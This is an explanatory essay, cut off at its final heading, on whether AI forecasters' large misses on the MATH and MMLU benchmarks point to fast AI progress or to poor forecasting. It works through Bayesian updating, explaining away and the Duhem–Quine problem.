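# Beaten AI forecasts: evidence of short timelines or of poor forecasting?

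## The benchmarks, the forecasts and what is meant by timelines

AI researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score successive systems. Since 2021 various groups have tried to predict those scores, and some of their best-known predictions were far too low. The most discussed case is MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for high-school students. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a crowd of paid forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on it by the end of June in each of the next four years. They expected 12.7% for June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt recounts in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023).

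People have drawn two conclusions from misses like this one, and the two may be compatible. Some conclude that AI is advancing faster than well-informed people thought, so AI powerful enough to transform society may be near. Others conclude that the miss is evidence of poor forecasting more than of fast progress in AI.

### What MATH and MMLU test

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, assembled 12,500 problems from contests such as the AMC and the AIME, which American schools use to find their best young mathematicians. They kept 5,000 for testing. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he could pick (the answer is seven). The system being tested writes an answer, and a program compares the final expression with the correct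 one, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. There is no partial credit and the questions are not multiple choice, so blind guessing scores very low.

For a human comparison, the same researchers gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. One who was indifferent to it got 13, and two who liked it got 14 and 15. A contest veteran and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 each, or 90%. The comparison is rough, since each problem is worth five percentage points.

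AI systems in early 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. The highest score came from a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained further on a large set of mathematics exercises. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. The researchers calculated that, if this trend continued, a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. That is more than 10<sup>23</sup> times as many as the 175 billion in GPT-3, the largest model they tested. Scores fell when they let models write out their working before answering. They concluded that large gains on MATH would probably require new algorithms.

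The other benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which much the same group built a little earlier. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice papers for medical licensing exams. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with no special training, scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on the scores of top test-takers on the real exams and, where no such scores existed, on what they call educated guesses.

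GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU when its prompt contained a few worked examples. The best result from before the summer of 2021 listed in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) is 53.9%, for a version of GPT-3 with extra training. This is much higher than the 6.9% on MATH, partly because random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU. The system had covered (53.9 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 39%, of the distance from guessing to a perfect score.

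The two tests also seem to measure different abilities. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated the difficulty of each MMLU question from the answers of 1,000 openly available models. They concluded that the overall score mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts and, to a lesser extent, how well it reasons. If they are right, a surprising MMLU score mostly means that forecasters misjudged models' recall. MATH problems take several steps to solve, so that test comes closer to measuring what people usually mean by thinking a problem through.

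Models have since saturated both tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and so close together that the test cannot reliably separate them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that several models score above 90% on MMLU, with a similar pattern on a 500-problem version of MATH, and the developers of the newest models often leave both scores out of their reports.

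### What a forecast contains

The 12.7% was only the middle of the crowd's forecast. A forecaster of this kind gives a probability distribution, spreading 100% of belief over all the results that might occur; Steinhardt, in *Forecasting AI Overview*, calls this a hallmark of the practice. His own forecast for MATH, which he published in July 2022 for the best score as of 30 June 2023, shows the parts:

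| Percentile | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| 10th | 55% |
| 33rd | 66% |
| 50th (median) | 73% |
| 80th | 84% |
| 90th | 90% |

Steinhardt thought the result was equally likely to be above or below his median forecast. He gave it a 10% chance of falling below his 10th percentile and an 80% chance of falling between his 10th and 90th percentiles, which were 55% and 90%. That range is his 80% credible interval. The actual score was 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below the median.

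The width of the distribution matters as much as its centre. If another forecaster had given the same median of 73% but an 80% interval of only 71% to 75%, the same 3.4-point error would have been much harder to reconcile with the forecast, because the result would have fallen outside the interval.

A forecasting question also needs rules for which results count. For the MATH question, a laboratory had to report the score by the deadline, in a paper or through an official channel, and the model could train on anything except the test problems. Steinhardt would settle ambiguous cases himself, and he called it "perhaps a bit sketchy" to be both forecaster and referee.

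Some obvious ways of paying forecasters reward them for misreporting their beliefs. One is to charge a penalty equal to the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who thinks a system has a 70% chance of passing a given mark, and says so, has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Stating 100% instead lowers the expected penalty to 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

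The Brier score repairs this by squaring the distance. The honest 70% now costs 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average, while a boastful 90% costs 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. A timid 50% also costs 0.25. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *r* should expect a penalty of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²,

and the forecaster controls only the squared term, which vanishes when *r* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when honesty gets the best expected score in this way. The idea stretches to whole distributions: apply the Brier score to every threshold (will the result exceed 10%, 11%, 12%?) and add up the penalties.

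A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time and her 90% intervals contain the result about 90% of the time. Even a calibrated forecaster should therefore expect about one result in ten to fall outside her 90% intervals, so it takes a run of misses to show that the intervals are too narrow. Steinhardt thinks that most novices make theirs too narrow.

A run of missed forecasts can be misleading, because a single advance in language models can raise scores on several benchmarks together. Forecasters who did not foresee the advance will then be wrong several times. Minerva, the Google model that reached 50.3% on MATH, also scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, where the model with the overall MMLU record scored 54.9%.

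### Who makes the forecasts

Hypermind, the platform Steinhardt hired in 2021, pays a crowd of forecasters for accuracy. Metaculus, unlike Hypermind, lets anyone make an account and enter a forecast, and it combines the entries into a community prediction. Open admission can help or hurt accuracy, since it lets in specialists as well as people who give a question two minutes.

Superforecasters are generalists with strong records in past forecasting tournaments, and they need not know much about AI. In the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, then tried to change each other's minds. The AI questions included scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute claims only that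 superforecasters have been accurate over short time horizons. The tournament was partly meant to find out whether their skill extends to events decades away.

The domain experts in that tournament were not a fair sample of the field. They had relevant publications or work history, but they were also unusual in volunteering to debate strangers for months. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

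Surveys can gather forecasts from many experts. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes how the researcher Katja Grace emailed leading AI scientists in 2016 and got answers from 352 of them, on everything from when AI would fold laundry to whether it would kill everyone. But survey respondents often answer quickly. Steinhardt noticed that experts he knew had badly underestimated progress in hallway remarks, while experts who wrote down numbers, with a little money at stake, did fairly well. He suspected this was partly because they put in more effort, and partly because people who bother to register a forecast are more likely to be right.

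Some newer projects mix the groups. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute polls its LEAP panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good records. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers the round of April and May 2026.

### Timelines and transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date of its arrival, so it has a median and intervals, as a forecast of a MATH score does. Many writers ask instead about artificial general intelligence or human-level AI, which could arrive in different years from transformative AI.

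The 2022 tournament provides an example in its forecasts for a milestone it called "Advanced AI". According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. The groups were small, with a little over thirty superforecasters and about two dozen experts, and their answers are now four years old. Both intervals span more than sixty years, so although the medians are fourteen years apart, each falls within the other group's interval.

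The short-timeline view is that transformative AI will arrive within about a decade, and the long-timeline view is that it will take several decades. Most people who have thought about it give some probability to each view and some to the years in between. "Shortening one's timeline" means moving probability towards earlier dates.

Nobody can yet check such a distribution against the outcome. Unlike a forecast of next June's MATH score, a forecast for 2060 cannot be given a Brier score until that year. The tournament's organisers therefore rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say. That gives forecasters a reason to think hard, but it cannot reveal an error that the whole group shares. The beaten benchmark forecasts attract so much attention because they are among the few cases where people with views about the future of AI have had those views checked against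 outcomes.

### Two readings of a beaten forecast

On the fast-progress reading, the 50.3% result is evidence about AI. Competent people formed a sensible expectation from what was known in 2021, and AI progressed faster than they expected. Anyone who shared their view of AI should now expect faster progress, and perhaps transformative AI sooner.

On the poor-forecasting reading, the expectation was unreasonable from the start. The forecasters either made their intervals too narrow, put in too little work, or relied on a trend with few data points. A better forecaster with the same evidence would have been much less surprised by the score, and someone who already expected rapid progress has learned little from it.

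The disagreement surfaced early, in the comments on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*, a post by the forecaster Eli Lifland. One participant argued that since everything seemed to have happened faster than forecast, human-level AI would probably come faster than expected too. The reply was that a few data points should not change anyone's view very much. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that the community there erred in the opposite direction, expecting more progress than occurred.

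Both readings can be true at once. A careful forecaster in 2021 might have put the median for MATH well above 12.7% and still been surprised by 50.3%, in which case some of the gap was bad forecasting and the rest was real news about AI. Poor forecasting can even be evidence for short timelines. If the habits that made people guess too low on MATH also affect their forecasts of transformative AI, then their median dates for it are too late. This doesn't follow if those habits affect only forecasts of test scores.

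## What forecasters predicted in 2021 and 2022, and what happened

### The Hypermind contest

In 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned six forecasting questions from Hypermind. He discussed the crowd's first answers that August in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, on his blog Bounded Regret. Two of the questions were geopolitical, including whether the United States or China would be running the larger AI experiments. The other four were each about the record score on one benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

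Two of the four benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, and the other two test vision. In Something Something v2, the system has to identify what people are doing with everyday objects in short video clips. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Steinhardt used a harder version, in which an attacker alters each picture very slightly to fool the system. Robust accuracy is the share of altered pictures that the system still classifies correctly.

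Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, but little money was at stake. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast. More distant years paid more, so a forecast for June 2022 paid less than $20 on average. Entries stayed open until the end of September 2021, nine months before the first deadline.

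The crowd expected progress on MATH to speed up each year. The record stood at 6.9%, and the central forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The range for 2025 ran from about 40% to 60%.

### The results of June 2022

Two of the first four results fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals, both on the high side.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference (points) | Place in the forecast distribution |
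|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Above the 90% interval, far into the tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Towards the upper end, inside the interval |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Towards the lower end, inside the interval |

The errors look even larger when measured against the gains forecasters expected. They expected the MATH record to rise by 5.8 points, but it rose by 43.4, about seven and a half times as much. On MMLU, they expected a gain of about 3 points over 53.9%, the best earlier score on Steinhardt's list, and the actual gain was nearly 14.

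If the intervals had been calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside would have been

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5%.

The real chance was probably higher, because scores on MATH and MMLU tend to rise together. Four results are too few to show much about calibration. The size of the forecasting error on MATH is more informative.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, which may have made the intervals look worse than they should have. Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% interval. He did not give the same explanation for MATH, where he called his prediction "quite poor".

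Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the only score that fell below the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because he regards robustness as a safety property and the other three benchmarks as measures of capability. But the shortfall was less than four points and within the range forecasters thought likely, so it is weak evidence that safety is falling behind. It does show that forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark, and their two large errors were both about language models.

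### Minerva and the one-day margin

The MATH result came from a single paper on Minerva, which Google released on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the forecast. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

Google's researchers built Minerva by further training PaLM, one of the company's large language models, on about 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical material. Minerva wrote out its working step by step before answering. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that doing this lowered the scores of the models they tested. The researchers also used majority voting, in which Minerva attempted each problem many times and they took the most common final answer as its answer. This helps because faulty attempts tend to go wrong in different ways, while sound ones arrive at the same answer.

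Before Minerva the record was still about 7%, according to *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*. If Steinhardt had set his deadline for 29 June, the result would have been about 7%, the lowest possible, since a record can't go down. The forecast of 12.7%, the best-known example of forecasters underestimating AI, would for a while have looked like an overestimate. The contest would have ended its first year with two benchmarks ahead of the forecast and two behind it. MMLU would still have been a clear miss, because a different model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, had set that record in March.

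Moving the deadline by a day would only have delayed the same conclusion about the MATH forecasts by a year. The crowd forecast 21% for June 2023, and Minerva alone would have put the result at 50.3%. The actual record by then was 69.6%, already above the whole range the crowd had given for 2025. A straight line between the crowd's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 reaches 50.3% around the end of May 2025, about 35 months after Minerva achieved that score.

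The counterfactual matters more for interpreting the 37.6-point error. The record on MATH stayed the same for more than a year, then rose sevenfold in a day when one laboratory published a serious attempt. To predict the record on a given date, a forecaster had to estimate both how well such an attempt would do and whether anyone would publish one in time.

A distribution for a quantity like this should have two humps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in 2021 saw a 55% chance that nobody would publish a serious attempt by June 2022, leaving the record at 7%. Otherwise, she thought the score was equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Her median is then 7%, lower than the crowd's. Yet she gives a 9% chance to a score of 50% or more (0.45 × 10/50), and her 95th percentile is about 54%, so the actual result falls inside her 90% interval. Comparing only the medians would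 make her forecast look worse than the crowd's.

Hypermind's forecasters had trouble expressing a belief of this shape because they couldn't combine several curves into one forecast, as Metaculus allows. Lifland said that with this option he would probably have put more weight on high scores, but he thought it 90% likely that a score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

### What AI researchers expected

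Hardly any of the people building AI systems wrote down a prediction for MATH, so the evidence on whether they expected the result is mostly recollection and inference.

Steinhardt's own view is the best documented, because he published it before the result. In August 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, because he expected the problems to stay hard for AI in the near future. He was not sure that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. A score of 80% by 2028, which seemed consistent with the forecasters' trend, struck him as "wild". He assumed that the forecasters were right and raised his expectations for the next four years. He never gave a distribution for 2022, so his accuracy for that year can't be scored.

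Steinhardt later argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He had expected less progress than the crowd did, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even less. His view of his colleagues' expectations was an impression. He described his own views as somewhat more aggressive than the median researcher's, while some of his students thought they were much more aggressive.

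When Steinhardt's group released the MATH dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI models could do. Steinhardt had worried about this a little himself.

Hendrycks and colleagues came closest to publishing an expectation when they extrapolated from how slowly performance improved with model size. They did not predict when better algorithms would arrive, so Minerva's results did not prove them wrong.

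Nearly all of this evidence comes from the group that built MATH, and people who write a hard test may be unusually inclined to think it will stay hard. The researchers training Minerva at Google presumably had higher expectations by the spring of 2022, but they had no reason to announce them. Some well-informed academics were surprised, but we don't know how surprised the field was as a whole.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

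The 2022 tournament is more useful on this point because AI specialists and generalists gave numerical forecasts on the same questions. It was also far more serious than the Hypermind contest. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his work on superforecasters, led the research team. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, his team asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The minimum pay for the minimum 36 hours works out to about $56 an hour.

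Over the tournament's four stages, participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they exchanged written arguments and revised their numbers. They could win prizes for good written rationales. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views about the long-run threats.

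The work could be tedious. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, recalled spending about ninety minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting so long for feedback that the reasoning had faded from memory. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another commenter cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The experts who finished were therefore an even more select group than those who signed up.

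Every account gives a total of 169 participants, but the accounts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute gave 89 superforecasters and 80 experts when it announced its accuracy results on X in September 2025. The later numbers must be right, because Hadshar's own table includes answers from 88 superforecasters about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Only 30 AI experts answered that question, since the 80 experts came from several fields.

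By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Three of them concerned scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of how well a system understands long passages of text. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the outcomes:

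| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These figures presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score is very unlikely. If so, both groups underestimated progress on all three benchmarks, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more each time.

The experts' errors were fairly mild, and the QuALITY result barely surprised them. But all three results came in high. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the three results as independent, the experts gave the combination a chance of 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435, or about 2.3%, and the superforecasters gave it about 0.13%. Those numbers exaggerate the surprise, because the three scores are not independent. If the scores were perfectly correlated, the chance of all three would equal the smallest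 of the three probabilities, which is 21.4% for the experts and 7.2% for the superforecasters. The right figures lie between these extremes, so the experts thought the combined outcome between 3 and 17 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were nearly equally accurate across the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. The gap on AI therefore does not seem to reflect a general difference in skill. The superforecasters had particular trouble with AI. The institute reports the same pattern, with even lower probabilities, for the question of when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

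Sources differ on which date the benchmark forecasts were for. In its posts on X, the institute says they were for June 2025. Steinhardt, who went through the tournament's data in 2023, says participants had to predict scores for 2024 and 2030. If the institute's date is right, the forecasters expected slightly slower progress than the same probabilities for 2024 would imply, because an extra year would make a high score easier to reach.

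The tournament is a second test of the forecasters, separate from the one on Hypermind, because it opened only weeks before Minerva appeared. Participants submitted their first forecasts in about July 2022, when Minerva had already scored 50.3% on MATH. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* reports that the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was then 55%. They therefore gave only a 5% chance that the score would rise by more than about five points in two years, apparently because many of them had not heard of Minerva's result. By the final forecasts, around October, their 95th percentile had risen to roughly 90%.

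The experts' first forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt suspects that some of the experts knew about Minerva before submitting them. If so, part of their early advantage came from following the news. That explains the gap in the final forecasts less well, because Minerva had been public for months by then.

A few people had private information about AI progress. One participant in both the tournament and Hypermind's forecasting says they stayed out of the MMLU question because they had learned the result of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before the public did. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, nearly 19 points above the June 2022 record. So some of the progress that surprised forecasters had already happened inside a laboratory while they were still making their forecasts.

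## How a surprise divides between the pace of AI and the quality of the forecast

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, and it can be used to calculate how far a missed forecast should move someone's timeline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, people who think rational belief must follow the laws of probability rely heavily on the theorem to explain learning.

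The rule is easiest to use with odds. Let *F* be the short-timeline view, *S* the long-timeline view and *E* some evidence, such as a score far above the forecast. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that one of the two views must be true. Then

P(*F* given *E*) / P(*S* given *E*) = [P(*F*) / P(*S*)] × [P(*E* given *F*) / P(*E* given *S*)].

The left side is the odds on the short-timeline view after seeing the evidence. The first bracket is the odds before seeing it, and the last bracket is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the evidence is under the short-timeline view than under the alternative.

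Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two views according to its likelihood ratio, however surprising it was. If a score had a 1% chance of occurring on either view, it should astonish everyone, but the ratio is 1, so nobody should change their timeline. A result with a 60% chance on the short-timeline view and a 20% chance on the long-timeline view would surprise few people, yet it triples the odds in favor of short timelines.

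Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that a theory isn't probably false just because it made an outcome that happened very unlikely. He borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A man owns two urns, one in which 2% of the balls are white and one in which 0.0001% are. He sends his valet to fetch one, then draws a white ball from it. That had only a 2% chance if the valet brought the first urn, but it is excellent evidence that he did, because a white ball was 20,000 times less likely from the other. In the same way, someone who argues that the long-timeline view made the MATH score very unlikely still has to say how likely the score was on the short-timeline view.

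The size of a surprise does limit the update. Bayes' theorem can also be written as

P(*F* given *E*) = P(*F*) × P(*E* given *F*) / P(*E*),

and since P(*E* given *F*) cannot exceed 1, the new belief cannot exceed P(*F*) / P(*E*). Someone who gave the short-timeline view a probability of 0.3, and was 90% sure of seeing the result, can end up no higher than 0.33. If she had given the result only a 1% chance, there would be no such limit. A big surprise leaves room for a big update without requiring one.

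### When the forecasters may be poor

The calculation so far treats the chance of the result under each view as known. In practice, many people got their expectations for MATH from the forecasters, who may not have been any good, so the forecasters' skill is a second unknown.

In the fast world, as this section calls it, the short-timeline view is true, and in the slow world it is false. Forecasters are good if they use the evidence sensibly and give ranges of the right width. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.3 that this is the fast world and 0.7 that the forecasters are good, and treats the two questions as independent. The actual score then turns out to be far above the forecast. All the numbers in the table are invented.

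| World | Forecasters | Belief before | Chance of the result | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Good | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00420 | 0.092 |
| Slow | Good | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.00245 | 0.054 |
| Fast | Poor | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.01800 | 0.394 |
| Slow | Poor | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.02100 | 0.460 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.04565 | 1.000 |

Each product is the belief before the result multiplied by the chance of the result. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the belief after the result. The belief that the forecasters are poor rises from 0.30 to 0.85 (0.394 + 0.460), and the belief in the fast world rises from 0.30 to 0.49 (0.092 + 0.394).

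The reader gets the likelihood ratio by averaging the result's probability over the two kinds of forecaster. That probability is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.074 in the fast world and 0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.0335 in the slow one, so the ratio is about 2.2. If she had been certain that the forecasters were good, the ratio would have been 0.02 / 0.005 = 4, and her belief in the fast world would have risen to 0.63. If she had been certain that they were poor, the ratio would have been 2, and her belief would have risen to 0.46.

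The ratio of 2.2 is much closer to the 2 for poor forecasters than to the 4 for good ones, even though the reader began by trusting the forecasters. This is because poor forecasters miss badly far more often. In the slow world they account for about 90% of the chance of a miss this large, so the combined ratio is 0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 2 = 2.2. A large miss therefore gives the reader less reason to believe that the forecasters were good.

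The physicist E. T. Jaynes analyses a more extreme case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his book *Probability Theory* (2003). Gloria Stewart reportedly made 37,100 guesses at cards, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Luck would have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, but she got 9,410, which is nearly 26 standard deviations too many. Jaynes agrees that luck can't explain this, but he still doesn't believe in telepathy, because cheating or faulty records would explain the score just as well and he thinks they were more likely to begin with. A more incredible score would strengthen his belief that something had gone wrong with the experiment.

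Poor forecasting can play the same role when a benchmark forecast fails. But fast AI progress is much more plausible than telepathy, and in the worked example it makes a large miss more likely even when the forecasting is poor. So the reader's belief in fast progress rises along with her distrust of the forecasters.

According to the total in the table, the reader should have given this result a probability of about 4.6% before seeing it. The probability was at most 2% if the forecasters were good, so most of the total comes from the chance that they were poor. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) applies this reasoning to safety assessments for particle physics experiments. When an argument puts the risk of disaster at almost nothing, the chance that the argument is flawed can matter more than the estimate itself.

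### What drives the answer

The most important number in the example is the probability of the result if the forecasters are poor and AI progress is slow. Only that number changes in the next table.

| Chance of the result (slow world, poor forecasters) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the fast world | Belief that the forecasters are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
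| 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

In all three rows the reader ends up confident that the forecasters were poor, but her probability for the fast world ranges from 0.33, barely above where it started, to 0.63. In the first row, poor forecasters miss as often in the slow world as in the fast one, so their misses don't help her tell which world she is in. In the last row, a miss is four times as likely in the fast world whether the forecasters are good or poor, so she can multiply her odds by the full ratio of 4 without judging the forecasters.

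Her initial trust in the forecasters matters less. With the original four chances, the likelihood ratio stays between 2 and 4 however much she trusts them.

So bad forecasting is a good objection to shortening one's timeline after the MATH result only if the same forecasters would have missed by about as much had AI progress been slow. That is plausible if they picked numbers carelessly. It is less plausible if they assumed that next year's record would look like this year's, because that assumption produces only small errors when progress is slow.

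### Explaining away

In the worked example, one miss is evidence both for fast progress and for poor forecasting. Evidence for one explanation counts against the other only once the reader knows about the miss. Before then, she gives fast progress a probability of 0.30, and learning whether the forecasters were good or poor would not change it. The miss raises it to 0.49. If she then learns from another source that the forecasters were poor, it falls to 0.46. If she learns that they were good, it rises to 0.63.

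Researchers in probabilistic reasoning call this explaining away. Pearl's *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014) describes how two independent causes become dependent once we observe an effect they share. In one example, either rain or a sprinkler could have made a pavement wet. When we see the wet pavement, we suspect both. If we then find that the sprinkler was on, we have less reason to think it rained.

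A University of Toronto lecture slide, *Explaining away*, has a more dramatic example, in which a house jumps because either a truck hit it or there was an earthquake. The slide assumes that each event has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and that either one alone makes the house jump half the time. After the jump, each explanation has a probability of about one half. Learning that there was an earthquake then lowers the probability that a truck hit the house to about 1 in 11,000.

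The MATH result is still evidence of fast progress after we learn that the forecasters were poor. In the house example, a truck is still twice as likely after news of the earthquake as it was before the house jumped, because a house hit by both is more likely to jump than one hit by an earthquake alone. That likelihood ratio of 2 is the same as in the worked example when the reader knows the forecasters are poor. The truck is unlikely again only because it was very unlikely to begin with. Fast AI progress had a prior probability of 0.30, so a ratio of 2 raises it to 0.46.

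Explaining away doesn't always happen. If the result has a 0.05 chance of occurring in a slow world with poor forecasters, learning that the forecasters were poor leaves the probability of the fast world at 0.63. If that chance is below 0.05, learning this raises the probability of the fast world.

### Which assumption takes the blame

Real forecasts rest on more than two assumptions. To turn a general view about AI into a figure like 12.7%, a forecaster has to make assumptions about whether scores on MATH follow the general pace of progress, whether new methods will work on the benchmark, and whether anyone will publish a serious attempt before the deadline. When the figure turns out wrong, the error could lie in any of these.

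Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Scientists can't test a hypothesis by itself, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. A failed prediction therefore leaves open which belief they should give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the term "holist underdetermination" for this.

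Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, uses Bayes' theorem to divide the blame for a failed prediction. His example comes from nineteenth-century astronomy. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained why the moon seemed to be gradually speeding up. John Couch Adams later found an error in the calculation, and the corrected prediction contradicted the observations. But the prediction also depended on the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

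Dorling supposes that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. He also estimates that only about 2% of the belief in rival theories went to ones that would produce the observed effect while keeping the auxiliary assumption. On these numbers, the failure lowers belief in Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.897 and belief in the auxiliary assumption from 0.6 to 0.003. Astronomers reacted in roughly this way, treating the failure as a minor embarrassment for Newton.

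Dorling shows that a failed prediction can lower the more probable of two beliefs further than the less probable one. If the astronomer starts with probabilities of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.99 for the auxiliary assumption, these fall to 0.75 and 0.165. Newton's theory loses less because nearly all its serious rivals had the same difficulty with the moon. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Most rival theories predicted that they would rise, so the failure counted heavily against Marx's theory.

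In the MATH case, the long-timeline view corresponds to Newton's theory, and the method of turning that view into a test score corresponds to the auxiliary assumption. If people with short timelines would have been just as astonished by a score of 50.3%, we should attribute most of the error to the method and hardly change our timelines. If they expected a score near that, the long-timeline view is closer to Marx's position, and the result should count more against it. Which is nearer the truth depends on the probabilities that people with different timelines actually gave.

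Dorling also found that the precision of the observation did not affect how the blame was divided, because it multiplied all the relevant chances by the same factor. The same holds for the worked example, where we could describe the result as "a score far above the forecast" or as "exactly 50.3%". The narrower description makes all four chances smaller, but if it reduces them all by the same factor, we end up with the same beliefs.

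This method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the inputs. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo (1996), a critic of Bayesian accounts of science, connects Dorling's work with a problem raised by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos thought scientists protect their core theories by blaming auxiliary hypotheses, and he conceded that they could defend any core theory this way. Bayesians believe Dorling's approach limits this freedom. But a reader who wants to keep her timeline can still decide, after seeing the score, that poor forecasters had a 20% chance of missing this badly in a slow world. She at least has to state that number to do the calculation, so other people can dispute it.

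### Repeated misses

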